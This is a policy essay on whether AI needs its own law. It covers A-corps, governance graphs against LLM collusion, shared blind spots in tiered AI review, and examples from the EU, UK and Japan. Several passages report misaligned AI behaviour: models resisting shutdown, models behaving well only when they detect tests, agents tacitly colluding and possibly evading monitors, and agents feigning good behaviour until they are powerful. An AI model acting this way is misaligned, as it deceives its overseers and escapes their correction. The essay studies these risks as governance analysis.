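In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out resistance. He points out that every feedback loop in it makes matters worse. Historically, people who feel threatened by a technology organise against it, and their opponents organise in turn, so trends often slow down or reverse. He expects serious conflict over AI to begin before it can displace everyone, because people react to what they think is coming.

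Jedlička is probably right that people would not give up their influence quietly. But a strike works because the employer needs the workers, so it would achieve little against a company that had already replaced them. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, when the harm is still small and fewer people feel threatened. This also weakens another reply in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, that people can wait and deal with the problem as it appears.

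*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) helps explain how people could use their influence while they have it. In its model, AI systems sometimes fail and need people to restore them. Good behaviour spreads if people mainly restore the systems that have treated them well, but being needed would not protect people who restored every system however it had treated them. The same applies to workers and soldiers, whose ability to refuse restrains nobody if they will serve any employer or government on any terms.

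### Inspecting, testing and retraining

AI could also be easier to restrain than people in some ways. A developer can test a model's response to an illegal order 10,000 times, with the model remembering none of the earlier tests, which a general cannot do with soldiers. If the model refused every time and the tests were independent, its true failure rate in such situations would probably be below 3 in 10,000. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of deception, although their methods are still imperfect, and developers can retrain a model that fails. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should refuse to break the law even when their principals order them to.

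If this worked, AI soldiers could be an improvement on human soldiers, many of whom have taken part in massacres. But the tests cover only situations that someone thought of, and a model that recognised a test might behave well only during it. A thousand copies of one model may also all obey an order that some of a thousand human soldiers would usually refuse or make public.

Retraining is an advantage only if the right people control it. A president who wanted a more obedient army would need years to replace its officers, and people would notice. If he controlled the training of the army's AI, he could use one update to stop every copy from refusing orders. A legislature could require a court or a second agency to approve such updates, but that requirement would again be a rule written for AI.

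### An AI with the Federal Reserve's powers

In an online forum discussion, one participant remarked that people are imperfect at keeping institutions open to correction. Another misread this as a claim that institutions are harder to control than AI, and objected that it is unfair to compare the Federal Reserve with today's AI models, which have far less power. The second participant thought the fair comparison would be with an AI system that had the Federal Reserve's abilities and powers. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and it does so within legal and ethical limits. Its mistakes do not threaten human survival. An AI system that replaced it and behaved equally well, the second participant thought, would look like a solution to the alignment problem. The first participant agreed that a fair standard of comparison is hard to find.

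Premise 4 needs a comparison between an institution run by people and the same institution run by AI, which nobody can yet make. The Federal Reserve behaves well partly because of the law and partly because of the people who work there. The twelve voting members who set interest rates live in the economy they manage, care about their reputations and can argue with one another in public. In 2025 the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, withstood months of pressure from President Trump to cut rates sharply. An AI system that set rates would be only as independent as its training had made it, and a president who could order it retrained could get rate cuts without having to pressure anyone.

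The participant who proposed the comparison still thought institutions might be harder to align than AI in some ways. Researchers cannot copy a central bank to test it, read its employees' minds or adjust its behaviour in small automatic steps, as they do when training a model. Powerful institutions already exist and can resist reform, whereas no AI system yet has the Federal Reserve's powers. Governments can therefore still introduce AI gradually. A central bank, for example, could have an AI system recommend interest rates for several years before giving it any authority, and keep enough economists on the staff to take over if it went wrong.

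## Putting AI systems inside corporate and institutional structures

A central bank that takes advice from an AI system still relies on its staff to catch the system's mistakes. Some scholars would go further and place AI agents in structures like those of companies and markets, with supervisors, property they can lose and fines for breaking the rules. Their proposals are the most direct test of premise 4, because these measures would act on the AI systems as well as their owners.

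### An older name for misalignment

A shopkeeper who hires a manager may pay an accountant to check the till. The manager may put up a deposit that he forfeits if he steals. Some money will still go missing, because stopping every small theft would cost more than the thefts. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling called the sum of these three amounts agency costs. A business with an AI agent has similar costs. Its staff spend time checking the agent's work, the agent uses computing time to record what it does, and some mistakes go unnoticed.

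Weitzel argues that corporate theorists call an agent's misalignment with its user "agency costs". Misalignment with society comes under "corporate purpose", the question of whom a company should serve. Corporate theory has made much more progress on the first problem than the second. Companies routinely use audits, spending limits and independent directors to constrain managers, but scholars have argued since at least the 1930s about whether directors should serve only shareholders or also workers and the public. So AI designers can borrow many methods for making an agent serve its user, but they will find little agreement on what it owes society.

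Weitzel tests one of these methods, multi-tiered governance. In a company, shareholders elect directors, directors appoint a chief executive, and managers supervise the staff. In an AI version, one agent might do the work while a second had to approve anything risky. Weitzel reports that a tiered structure improved control and performance over a single agent, but Shen and colleagues found that teams of agents did better on business goals and worse on ethics. The two findings are compatible, because better control helps whoever gives the instructions, and a well-organised team can carry out a harmful instruction more effectively than a single agent.

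Tiers also help less if they all run on the same model. If an agent proposes 1,000 harmful actions and its reviewer catches 90% of them, 100 get through. But if the reviewer is a copy of the agent and shares the blind spot behind half of the proposals, it will miss those 500 and 10% of the rest, so 550 will get through.

Developers can build AI systems in tiers without any change in the law. Ordinary negligence law might even push them to, since a jury could ask whether a careful developer would have had a second agent check the first. Weitzel's proposal is therefore compatible with premise 5. But a negligence suit comes after the harm, so a government that wanted a second check on every powerful system from the start would have to require it by rule.

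### Working out which AI did it

Courts can penalise an AI agent only if they can identify it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, opens with an imaginary case set in 2030. Someone lets Claude speed up their home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults agents built on an OpenAI model, and sends cheap agents built on the Chinese model Qwen to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

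Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two tasks, one of which they call thin identity. It means tying each action by an AI agent to a person or company, much as banks must identify their customers. This is difficult because an agent has no body, may exist for only a few seconds, and often works with agents from other developers. People who might be liable also have a reason to keep their agents hard to trace.

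Thick identity means sorting AI systems into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agents themselves. The argument for this is that penalties should fall on whoever can prevent the harm. If a Walmart employee decides to attack customers, the company may have no way of knowing beforehand. The law punishes the employee, who knew and could have chosen not to attack. An AI agent's owner may likewise not know what the agent will do next, and checking every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

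A penalty deters an agent only if it frustrates that agent's goals. *How to Count AIs* illustrates this with twins, Anna and Betty, whose crimes are always blamed on Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, and a court has to punish both to deter them. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair of twins. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when told that no other copy of them existed. This suggests that some models treat their copies as partial substitutes for themselves, but a court couldn't use it to determine which copies count as one agent.

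### A company run by AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would avoid the problem of counting agents by creating a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". People would own it and AI agents would run it. It would work as follows:

1. The owners register the A-corp, disclose who they are, and give its digital key to an AI manager. The A-corp can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued.
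2. The manager issues limited permissions to other agents. For example, one may read network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100.
3. Anyone dealing with one of these agents checks its permission against a public register, which takes a fraction of a second.
4. Whatever an agent does with the key or a valid permission counts as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp cannot escape liability by blaming a rogue subordinate.
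5. If the A-corp does harm, a court can take its assets. The owners normally lose only what they invested, although a court could go after their other property if they had used the A-corp for fraud or given it too little money.

Registration would connect an agent's actions to its owners, at least for agents that use the system. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib rely on competition for resources to produce units with coherent goals. An agent needs computing power whatever its goals are, and the A-corp's money pays for it. A manager that gave full control to an agent with different goals could see the money spent on those goals or lost in a lawsuit. It therefore has reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals and to give others narrow permissions, much as a company's founders treat new employees. Managers that judge badly will run out of money, and their A-corps will close.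 Each surviving A-corp should then behave like a single agent, however many AI systems it contains. It should also take care not to harm anyone, because paying damages would leave it less money for its goals.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib raise a difficulty with this reasoning in a footnote. An AI manager has its own reason to protect the A-corp's money only if it expects to use that money, but the owners can withdraw it. They suggest that owners might in effect pay the agents a salary by letting them spend some of the money on their own goals. Alignment researchers, however, are trying to build AI systems with no private goals to spend money on. If they succeed, fining an A-corp will achieve little more than fining its owners would. If they fail, A-corps will supply money and computing power to systems whose goals nobody chose.

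### Coherent but harmful

Competition removes A-corps that cannot hold on to their money, but some harmful A-corps would have little trouble doing so. Suppose 200 A-corps each start with $200,000. Half pay for a safety precaution and earn $50,000 a year. The others skip it and earn $100,000 a year, but each has a 5% chance every year of an accident that does $2 million of damage and bankrupts it. Each year, the precaution costs an A-corp $50,000 and prevents an expected $100,000 of harm, so it is well worth taking.

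After five years, the 100 careful A-corps have $450,000 each, or $45 million in total. About 23 of the careless ones have gone bankrupt, but the other 77 have $700,000 each, or about $54 million in total. The careless group has grown faster even though the courts caught every offender and took all its assets. The victims have suffered about $46 million of damage and recovered only a small part of it. This is the judgment-proof problem, and it would be worse for A-corps than for ordinary companies if A-corps were cheaper to create. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could tell which A-corps were careful.

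An A-corp with coherent goals could also do harm that the law allows or does not yet punish. American tobacco companies were profitable and well organised for decades before a 1998 settlement with the states required the largest of them to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. An A-corp that was very good at getting people to gamble might prosper in the same way. It would respond to liability as its designers hoped, but it would face none for the harm it caused.

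Selection also requires companies to differ from one another, as ordinary companies do in their managers and habits. If models from three or four developers ran nearly every A-corp, these companies might all share a fault, in which case the bankruptcy of one would not make room for a better one.

The most dangerous case is an A-corp that behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that a misaligned agent would seek resources anyway, and that it is better if it gathers them where a court can see and seize them. They add that agents with a steady lawful income have less to gain by rebelling, and that other A-corps would have reason to stop a rebel because they profit from trade and order. The point about visible assets is good as long as agents can't easily avoid registering. The other replies hold only while A-corps gain more from trading with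 people than from taking their property.

### Argentina's automated companies

The A-corp borrows heavily from company law, but it also needs new rules specific to AI. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib do not expect voluntary registration to be enough, because someone run over by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI, and a money launderer would prefer an agent that nobody can trace. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, they propose three measures that they call modest: a public digital register, compulsory registration in fields such as finance and healthcare, and a duty on some businesses to check identities.

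Argentina may adopt the corporate form without most of these safeguards. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill that would allow "automated companies" run by AI agents. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that the bill would replace the country's 1972 companies law and has raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the draft still requires a human in charge, which seems to contradict the title of PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026).

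Under the bill, an automated company would have to state in its charter that it is automated and include "Automatizada" in its name. It would also be liable, with its assets, for harm caused by its AI agents. CLS Blue Sky Blog supports that liability but points out that the bill doesn't require digital keys or disclosure of who ultimately owns the company. A victim could therefore be entitled to damages but unable to find out which company's agent caused the harm.

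The historian Yuval Noah Harari opposes corporate personhood for AI, warning that it would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answer that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would at least make them visible. That is true, but legal standing would also let an agent build up wealth in a company of its own, which it cannot do today even though it can spend from its owner's bank account.

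The governing party revived the committee debate in August despite the criticism (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). The bill was still a proposal in late September, when iProfesional's *Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin empleados* (2026) described the alarm it had caused among AI experts.

### Rules that a machine enforces

The case for A-corps assumes that AI agents will change their behaviour to avoid losing money. A group of researchers has tested this assumption, using an approach they call Institutional AI. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues set out the theory in *Institutional AI* (2026). They doubt that training alone can make agents safe, because a model may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved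 the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. Pierucci and colleagues also argue that agents that behave well on their own may drift into collusion when they deal with one another. They therefore propose changing the agents' surroundings so that agents can best achieve their goals by following the rules.

Their main tool is the governance graph, a public document that a computer can read and that nobody can alter during a run. It lists the positions an agent can be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, what evidence moves an agent from one position to another, and how the agent can return to good standing. One program watches for violations. A second applies only the penalties in the document and has no discretion over them. A permanent log records each step.

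A companion paper by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), also called *Institutional AI*, tests a governance graph on Cournot competition. In this standard economic model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm does best by producing a fairly large amount, but all of them would earn more if they all produced less or divided the market.

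The researchers built on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two firms could sell the same two products. One firm could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output. If the firms compete on both products, each price settles at about 63 and each firm earns about 1,440 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, the prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Lin and colleagues found that language models divided the market in this way without instructions to collude or any way to communicate with each other.

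Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the game 90 times under each of three sets of rules. The agents used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matching and mixed pairs. The first set had no rules against collusion. The second banned it in the agents' instructions. The third used a governance graph that imposed warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension from the market. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

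| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more when it was in place. Monitoring and fines reduced the average score in all six pairings. These agents had no careers to lose and could not go to prison, so this result is among the most direct evidence for premise 4.

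As with damages against companies, the expected fine has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking the rules. In the example above, each firm gains about 360 a round by dividing the market. The lowest fine, 35% of 1,800, is 630, so it deters only if the monitoring program catches the firm more than about 56% of the time. With a fine of 100%, the program needs to catch the firm only about 20% of the time. The chance of detection could be high in the experiment because all output was public and the program could monitor it constantly. Real cartels operate in secret, and the economists Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated in 1991 that the American authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year.

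The program issued 427 fines, 303 warnings and 12 suspensions in 90 runs, but about a quarter of the runs still ended in strong or severe collusion.

The measured improvement may overstate the benefit to customers. The monitoring program looked for one firm dominating a product and for firms specialising in one product, and the researchers used much the same signs to score collusion. Agents could therefore have improved their scores by avoiding the patterns that led to fines while still keeping prices high. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests that customers did benefit, but the fines account for part of that fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to evade fixed thresholds. The models were also small by the standards of late 2026, and more capable agents would probably be better at evading them.

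More fundamentally, fines mattered to the agents because their task was to make a profit. A fine would matter much less to an agent that was pursuing a scientific discovery or trying to avoid being shut down, unless it needed the money for that purpose. A governance graph can suspend such an agent, but only from systems its operators control.

Whether a governance graph requires new law depends on who imposes it. An online marketplace could put one in its contract with sellers and suspend any agent that broke the rules, under ordinary contract law. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale may not mind high prices. A government would need new law to impose the same rules, because American competition law generally prohibits agreements to divide a market, and these agents never made one. Each adjusted to what the other did, which is usually legal. Legislators would have to ban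 the resulting division of the market either for every business, which would be a large change to general law, or only for AI agents, which would be an AI-specific rule.

### Someone who can answer for it

Christian List's proposal focuses more on responsibility than on deterrence. He would license an AI system for high-stakes work only if the system, or a legal representative acting for it, was fit to bear responsibility for what it did. This would deal with responsibility gaps in advance, because a system that nobody could answer for would never start such work.

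Being fit to bear responsibility is a higher standard than responding to fines. List requires an entity to be able to judge its options as right or wrong, and the agents in the Cournot experiment showed no sign of doing so when they ignored a written ban but responded to penalties. An agent that avoids fraud only because the expected fine exceeds the gain will commit fraud when the fine or the chance of detection is too low. But List's standard is harder to test, because an examiner would need evidence of how the system behaved when it had something to gain by cheating.

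In the near future most licences would therefore depend on a representative. European medicines law similarly requires a manufacturer to employ a "qualified person" who certifies each batch before sale. That works because the person can inspect the batch and refuse to sign. Nobody could check every decision of a hospital AI system that ranks thousands of patients a day, so the representative would have to vouch for its design, testing and shutdown arrangements. A developer might appoint someone with little money and no authority, who would take the blame without being able to prevent harm. A licensing body could guard against this by requiring insurance and giving the representative the power to stop the system.

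Governments have long licensed surgeons and pilots. A licensing requirement that applied only to AI systems would still be an AI-specific rule, though some of it might not need a new statute. An agency that already approves medical devices or aircraft could perhaps use its existing powers to refuse an AI system if nobody competent took responsibility for it. But there is usually no such agency for AI agents that trade, negotiate or write software.

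## When a technology needs rules of its own

According to Premise 5, rules written for AI add little. Its defenders therefore have to show that existing law can fill gaps such as the lack of an agency to license AI agents that trade or write software. Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet in the 1990s.

### The law of the horse

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge, told a conference on internet law that its subject was no more a field than "the law of the horse". Courts have decided many cases about horse sales, racing, kicks and veterinary care. A course that collected them would teach very little, because injury law covers the kicks and contract law covers the sales. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) advised lawyers to get the general law right and then apply it to computer networks.

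He thought lawyers' beliefs about new technology were usually wrong, and he expected his own knowledge of the internet to be out of date within five years. He also argued that an offence does not become a different offence when it becomes easier to commit. If computers made illegal copying more tempting, the government should assign more prosecutors to it and keep the substance of the law the same. He did support some new rules. Where technology had made a right unclear, he wanted legislators to clarify it. He also wanted proper property rights in internet addresses, because satirists had taken some that looked like those of presidential campaigns.

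Lawrence Lessig, then Easterbrook's colleague at the University of Chicago, was in the audience, and he replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that a general rule may work only because of some fact that nobody thought to mention. A shopkeeper can obey a ban on selling pornography to children because he can see that a customer is nine years old. On a website in the 1990s, a child's request looked the same as an adult's, so the same ban achieved almost nothing there. Similarly, a shopper would notice an employee following her around with a notebook and could leave, but a website can record the same information without her knowing.

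Lessig proposed changing the software. A legislature could, for example, encourage browsers that disclosed to websites only that a user was a child. He warned against broader designs, such as digital identity cards that also showed nationality, because governments could use them to control far more than pornography. Since July 2025 Britain has required pornographic websites to check users' ages, often with a face scan or an identity document.

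The two men disagreed most clearly about costs. Lessig reported that spammers could buy ten million email addresses for $100. If one recipient in a million bought something that earned the sender $20, the sender would make $200. Sending ten million letters at 30 cents each would have cost $3 million, so postage had limited junk mail without legal restrictions. Easterbrook's remedy, more prosecutors, works only if the conduct is already illegal, and much spam was not. Lessig suggested making spam more expensive by treating it as trespass or requiring senders to label it.

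### Technology neutrality

Lawyers call a general rule technology-neutral because it applies whatever tools people use. Such rules tend to last longer than rules written for one technology. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, drafted the AI Act in 2021 around particular uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators had to add a chapter on models that can be used for many purposes.

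Technology-neutral rules have drawbacks too. Lessig's example of the shopkeeper shows that a rule can be neutral in its wording and still fail for one technology. Rules that cover every technology also tend to rely on words like "reasonable", and a company may have to wait years for a court to decide what those words mean.

A neutral rule can also cover too much. Suppose California had wanted a rule that gave early warning of the Hugging Face attack without mentioning AI. If it had required every business to report unexpected behaviour by its software, officials would have received thousands of reports about billing errors. Requiring companies to report any break-in committed by their own software would have worked better. But hardly anyone except AI developers and their customers would have had anything to report, so in practice it would have been a rule about AI.

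### Three questions

The horse debate suggests three questions for deciding whether a technology needs rules of its own:

- **New harm.** Does it create a harm that no general rule reaches?
- **Missing fact.** Does it remove a fact that general rules rely on?
- **Timing.** Does someone have to act before anyone is hurt, when no existing rule requires it?

A yes to any of these questions is a reason to look for a new rule, but it doesn't show that the rule would work or that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief, warned that popular proposals such as licensing might miss the risks they were meant to address, and that a single AI regulator would overlap with agencies that already had powers over AI. The new rule may not need to be about AI either, since legislators can sometimes fix the problem by widening a general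 rule.

### A cloned voice

Suppose a criminal uses AI to copy a woman's voice, then phones her father and asks for money. The harm is not new, since this is fraud just as it would be if the criminal were a good mimic. But the father now lacks a fact he needs, because a familiar voice is no longer good evidence of who is calling. The fraud has also become cheaper to commit. If each call takes $5 of the criminal's time and one in a thousand earns him $3,000, he takes in an average of $3 a call and loses $2. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents, he gains $2.90 a call.

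General law has handled this fairly well so far. In 2024 the American communications regulator ruled that a 1991 law on calls with artificial voices also covers AI-generated voices, which is the kind of clarification Easterbrook allowed. Since October 2024 British payment companies have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people tricked into making a bank transfer. That gives banks a reason to stop suspicious transfers, whether or not the fraudster used AI.

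Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend similar defences against phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) points out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or theft. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Premise 5 looks mostly right for fraud.

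### Biased hiring

Discrimination in hiring is already illegal in most rich countries. The European Commission's online guide to the AI Act nevertheless calls existing legislation insufficient because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which may make it hard to tell whether a job applicant was treated unfairly.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can see how a human manager reaches a decision either. Discrimination law already deals with this by comparing outcomes. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software shortlists 40 of the men and 24 of the women. The women's success rate is 60% of the men's, and American agencies have long treated anything below 80% as a warning sign, whatever the reason for the gap. Software is also easier to test than a manager, since an investigator can submit the same CV a thousand times under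 different names.

Applicants usually lack access to the figures. A duty to keep and disclose them could apply to every employer, whether or not it uses software. But AI may also create a new harm. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all qualified applicants. If they decide independently, about one qualified applicant in a thousand is rejected by all ten, but if they all use the same software with the same settings, half are. Someone the software rejects everywhere because of the layout of her CV has no remedy under discrimination law.

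Evidence on how well either approach works is limited. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers can largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell how many of the others were breaking it. Britain's data-protection regulator, applying general law, audited companies that sell AI recruitment tools and found some that guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted nearly all. They had agreed to the audits, so they may have been more careful than most. Even so, an existing regulator with access to the software seems to have achieved more than a new rule that left employers to judge whether it applied to them.

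Narayanan and Kapoor add that it may be a mistake to label a whole field such as hiring "high-risk". Software that ranks candidates can ruin someone's chances, while software that turns scanned CVs into text is fairly harmless.

### A model that learns to deceive

Suppose a developer rewards a model during training for behaving honestly in tests, and the model learns to recognise tests and behave honestly only then. Nobody has bought the model or suffered any loss, so fraud and liability law do not yet apply.

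Safety law also generally assumes that a product behaves the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, which eventually cost the company tens of billions of dollars under general environmental law. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose, so investigators could look for documents and witnesses. If an AI model learns in training to detect tests and behave differently during them, there may be nobody who intended it or knows about it.

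Timing matters most here because someone has to look for the deception before the model gets access to anything important, and the company may give it that access internally long before a release.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers already test for it, and AI can help detect it. They also expect any system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. For example, people would not trust a robot with further tasks if it stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly.

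This would catch clumsy systems, but a model that recognises tests would pass the early ones for the wrong reason. Engineering problems can also still need rules, which is why governments inspect bridges. A better objection is that nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is honest, so a law could not sensibly demand proof. A law could still require developers to run the tests that exist, keep the results, report failures and let outsiders check. Premise 5 is least convincing for this case.

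### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of deception is part of a larger argument that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because organisations change slowly, and they expect people to stay in control. They point out that most high-risk industries already have rules that apply with or without AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor particularly oppose what they call nonproliferation, attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning the publication of models. The techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so such limits would have to become harsher over time. If the limits worked, everyone would depend on a few models, and a flaw in one of them could affect thousands of products. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, preparing society to withstand attacks and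 accidents, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. But they also support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and transparency requirements for developers. So even they, who make the best-known case for treating AI as a normal technology, accept premise 5 only in part.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs but not of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he asked whether AI is normal and concluded that its dangers justify extraordinary rules to stop companies selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm,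 or bypasses normal government process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They recall that the United States once treated encryption software as a danger and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The same technology later made online banking possible.

They also admit that resilience, the approach they favor, needs many agencies to pass laws, spend money and work together, and that the American federal government is bad at this. Officials may then use whatever powers they already have. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) describes a US government order for Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had disabled both models for every customer. A government without a statute for such cases may still intervene in AI, and a statute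 could at least set out the grounds for an order and a way to appeal it.

Narayanan has since acknowledged limits to the argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September he wrote that handing work to AI is harmless enough while people still oversee the process as a whole. He said a closed loop with no people in it would be different, and called such a loop a better target for regulation than the computing power behind a model. He does not think such a loop is close, but a rule against creating one would be a rule written for AI.

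Such a rule would have to define the self-improvement loop. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology asks how to tell true self-improvement from the routine use of AI in research. If the definition were badly written, a company might fall outside the rule because one employee approved every change, even without understanding any of them.

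Those who most fear a loss of control want to act sooner. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers a plan by six writers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who also worked on the scenario *AI 2027*. They propose interventions to spread the arrival of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, to give society time to prepare. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that AI differs too much from earlier technologies to manage without governance of its own.

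The disagreement is largely about whether there will be a warning. If AI systems improve gradually, legislators can wait for evidence, as Easterbrook advised, and write better rules. If a closed loop could form within a year or two, a legislature that began work afterwards would be too late. Legislators could compromise by passing a law now that takes effect only when a developer comes close to such a loop. The law would impose little burden if Narayanan is right and nobody gets there soon, though somebody would have to inspect developers to know whether any were close.

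Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, thinks it is a mistake to search for one decisive moment. He argues that AI safety is a political struggle with no end, and that better technical alignment cannot be enough. Nuclear weapons, for example, do almost exactly what their owners want, and the remaining danger comes from the owners. He would therefore concentrate on expert government agencies, transparency and preparation for disasters. Critics reply that institutions can only require safe methods that somebody has invented, just as rules for virus laboratories depend on engineers who can build secure ones. Several of the institutions Casper wants would exist only because of AI, so his position is not simply support for general institutions.

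### Britain, Japan and the European Union

Britain has relied most on existing regulators. In 2023 its government gave them five principles, including fairness and transparency, and asked them to apply these using the powers they already had. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but had not published a bill by the end of 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but only with the developers' agreement.

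Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that contains almost no binding duties for companies. It set up a national strategy office under the prime minister. The government can investigate harm and give advice, and companies are expected to cooperate, but the law sets no fines. Although the law was written for AI, in practice Japan relies mostly on general law.

The EU's AI Act goes much further. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting CVs, deciding on loans or assisting in surgery. Companies responsible for these uses must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In June the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that postponed these duties to December 2027 for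 uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). The earlier date is more than six years after the Commission proposed the law.

Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, notes that from August banks still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. The EU's AI Office also gained its powers over general-purpose models that month, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Philip Haynes, in ALFIE's commentary *EU AI Act implementation*, adds that the package simplified duties for smaller organisations. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI, complains that the EU has only given itself more time.

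The three approaches differ little on fraud and most on the deceptive model:

| | Cloned voice | Biased hiring | Deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Fraud law, refunds from banks | Equality and data-protection law | Voluntary testing |
| Japan | Fraud law | Employment and data-protection law | Government advice, no fines |
| EU | National fraud law | Equality and data-protection law, with AI Act duties from December 2027 | AI Act duties for the most capable models, with fines possible since August 2026 |

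The EU's high-risk duties have never applied, so nobody can yet say whether they work. The AI Office has had its powers over general-purpose models for only four months. Those powers mainly cover models that companies put on the market, so it is less clear what the office could do about a model that a developer uses only internally.

One incident allows a rough comparison between general law and rules written for AI. In January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Within weeks, Britain's media regulator and the European Commission had both opened investigations under general laws on online platforms, and Japan's government had asked X to improve its safeguards. X restricted the feature that month, before anyone had imposed a fine. General law was quick enough to put pressure on a large company with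 a reputation to protect. But the British regulator pointed out that its law did not cover every chatbot, because Parliament had written it mainly for search engines and material that users share with one another. The EU used the Digital Omnibus to add a ban on AI systems that make such images to the AI Act. The European Commission lists the ban, which takes effect in December 2026, as the Act's ninth prohibition.

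## Whether AI rules should attach to models, uses or developers

The ban the EU added after the Grok scandal applies to a use of AI, while the AI Office's newest powers apply to models. Every rule written for AI needs a regulatory trigger, a fact that makes the rule apply to someone. Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to help decide on loans. A model-based rule might apply because the developer used enormous computing power to train the chatbot. A use-based rule might apply because lending decisions can be unfair. An entity-based rule might apply because the developer spends billions of dollars a year on AI research, whatever it builds.

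Ball and Ramakrishnan favour the entity-based kind, because they think the other two may miss the most serious risks from frontier AI.

### Counting calculations

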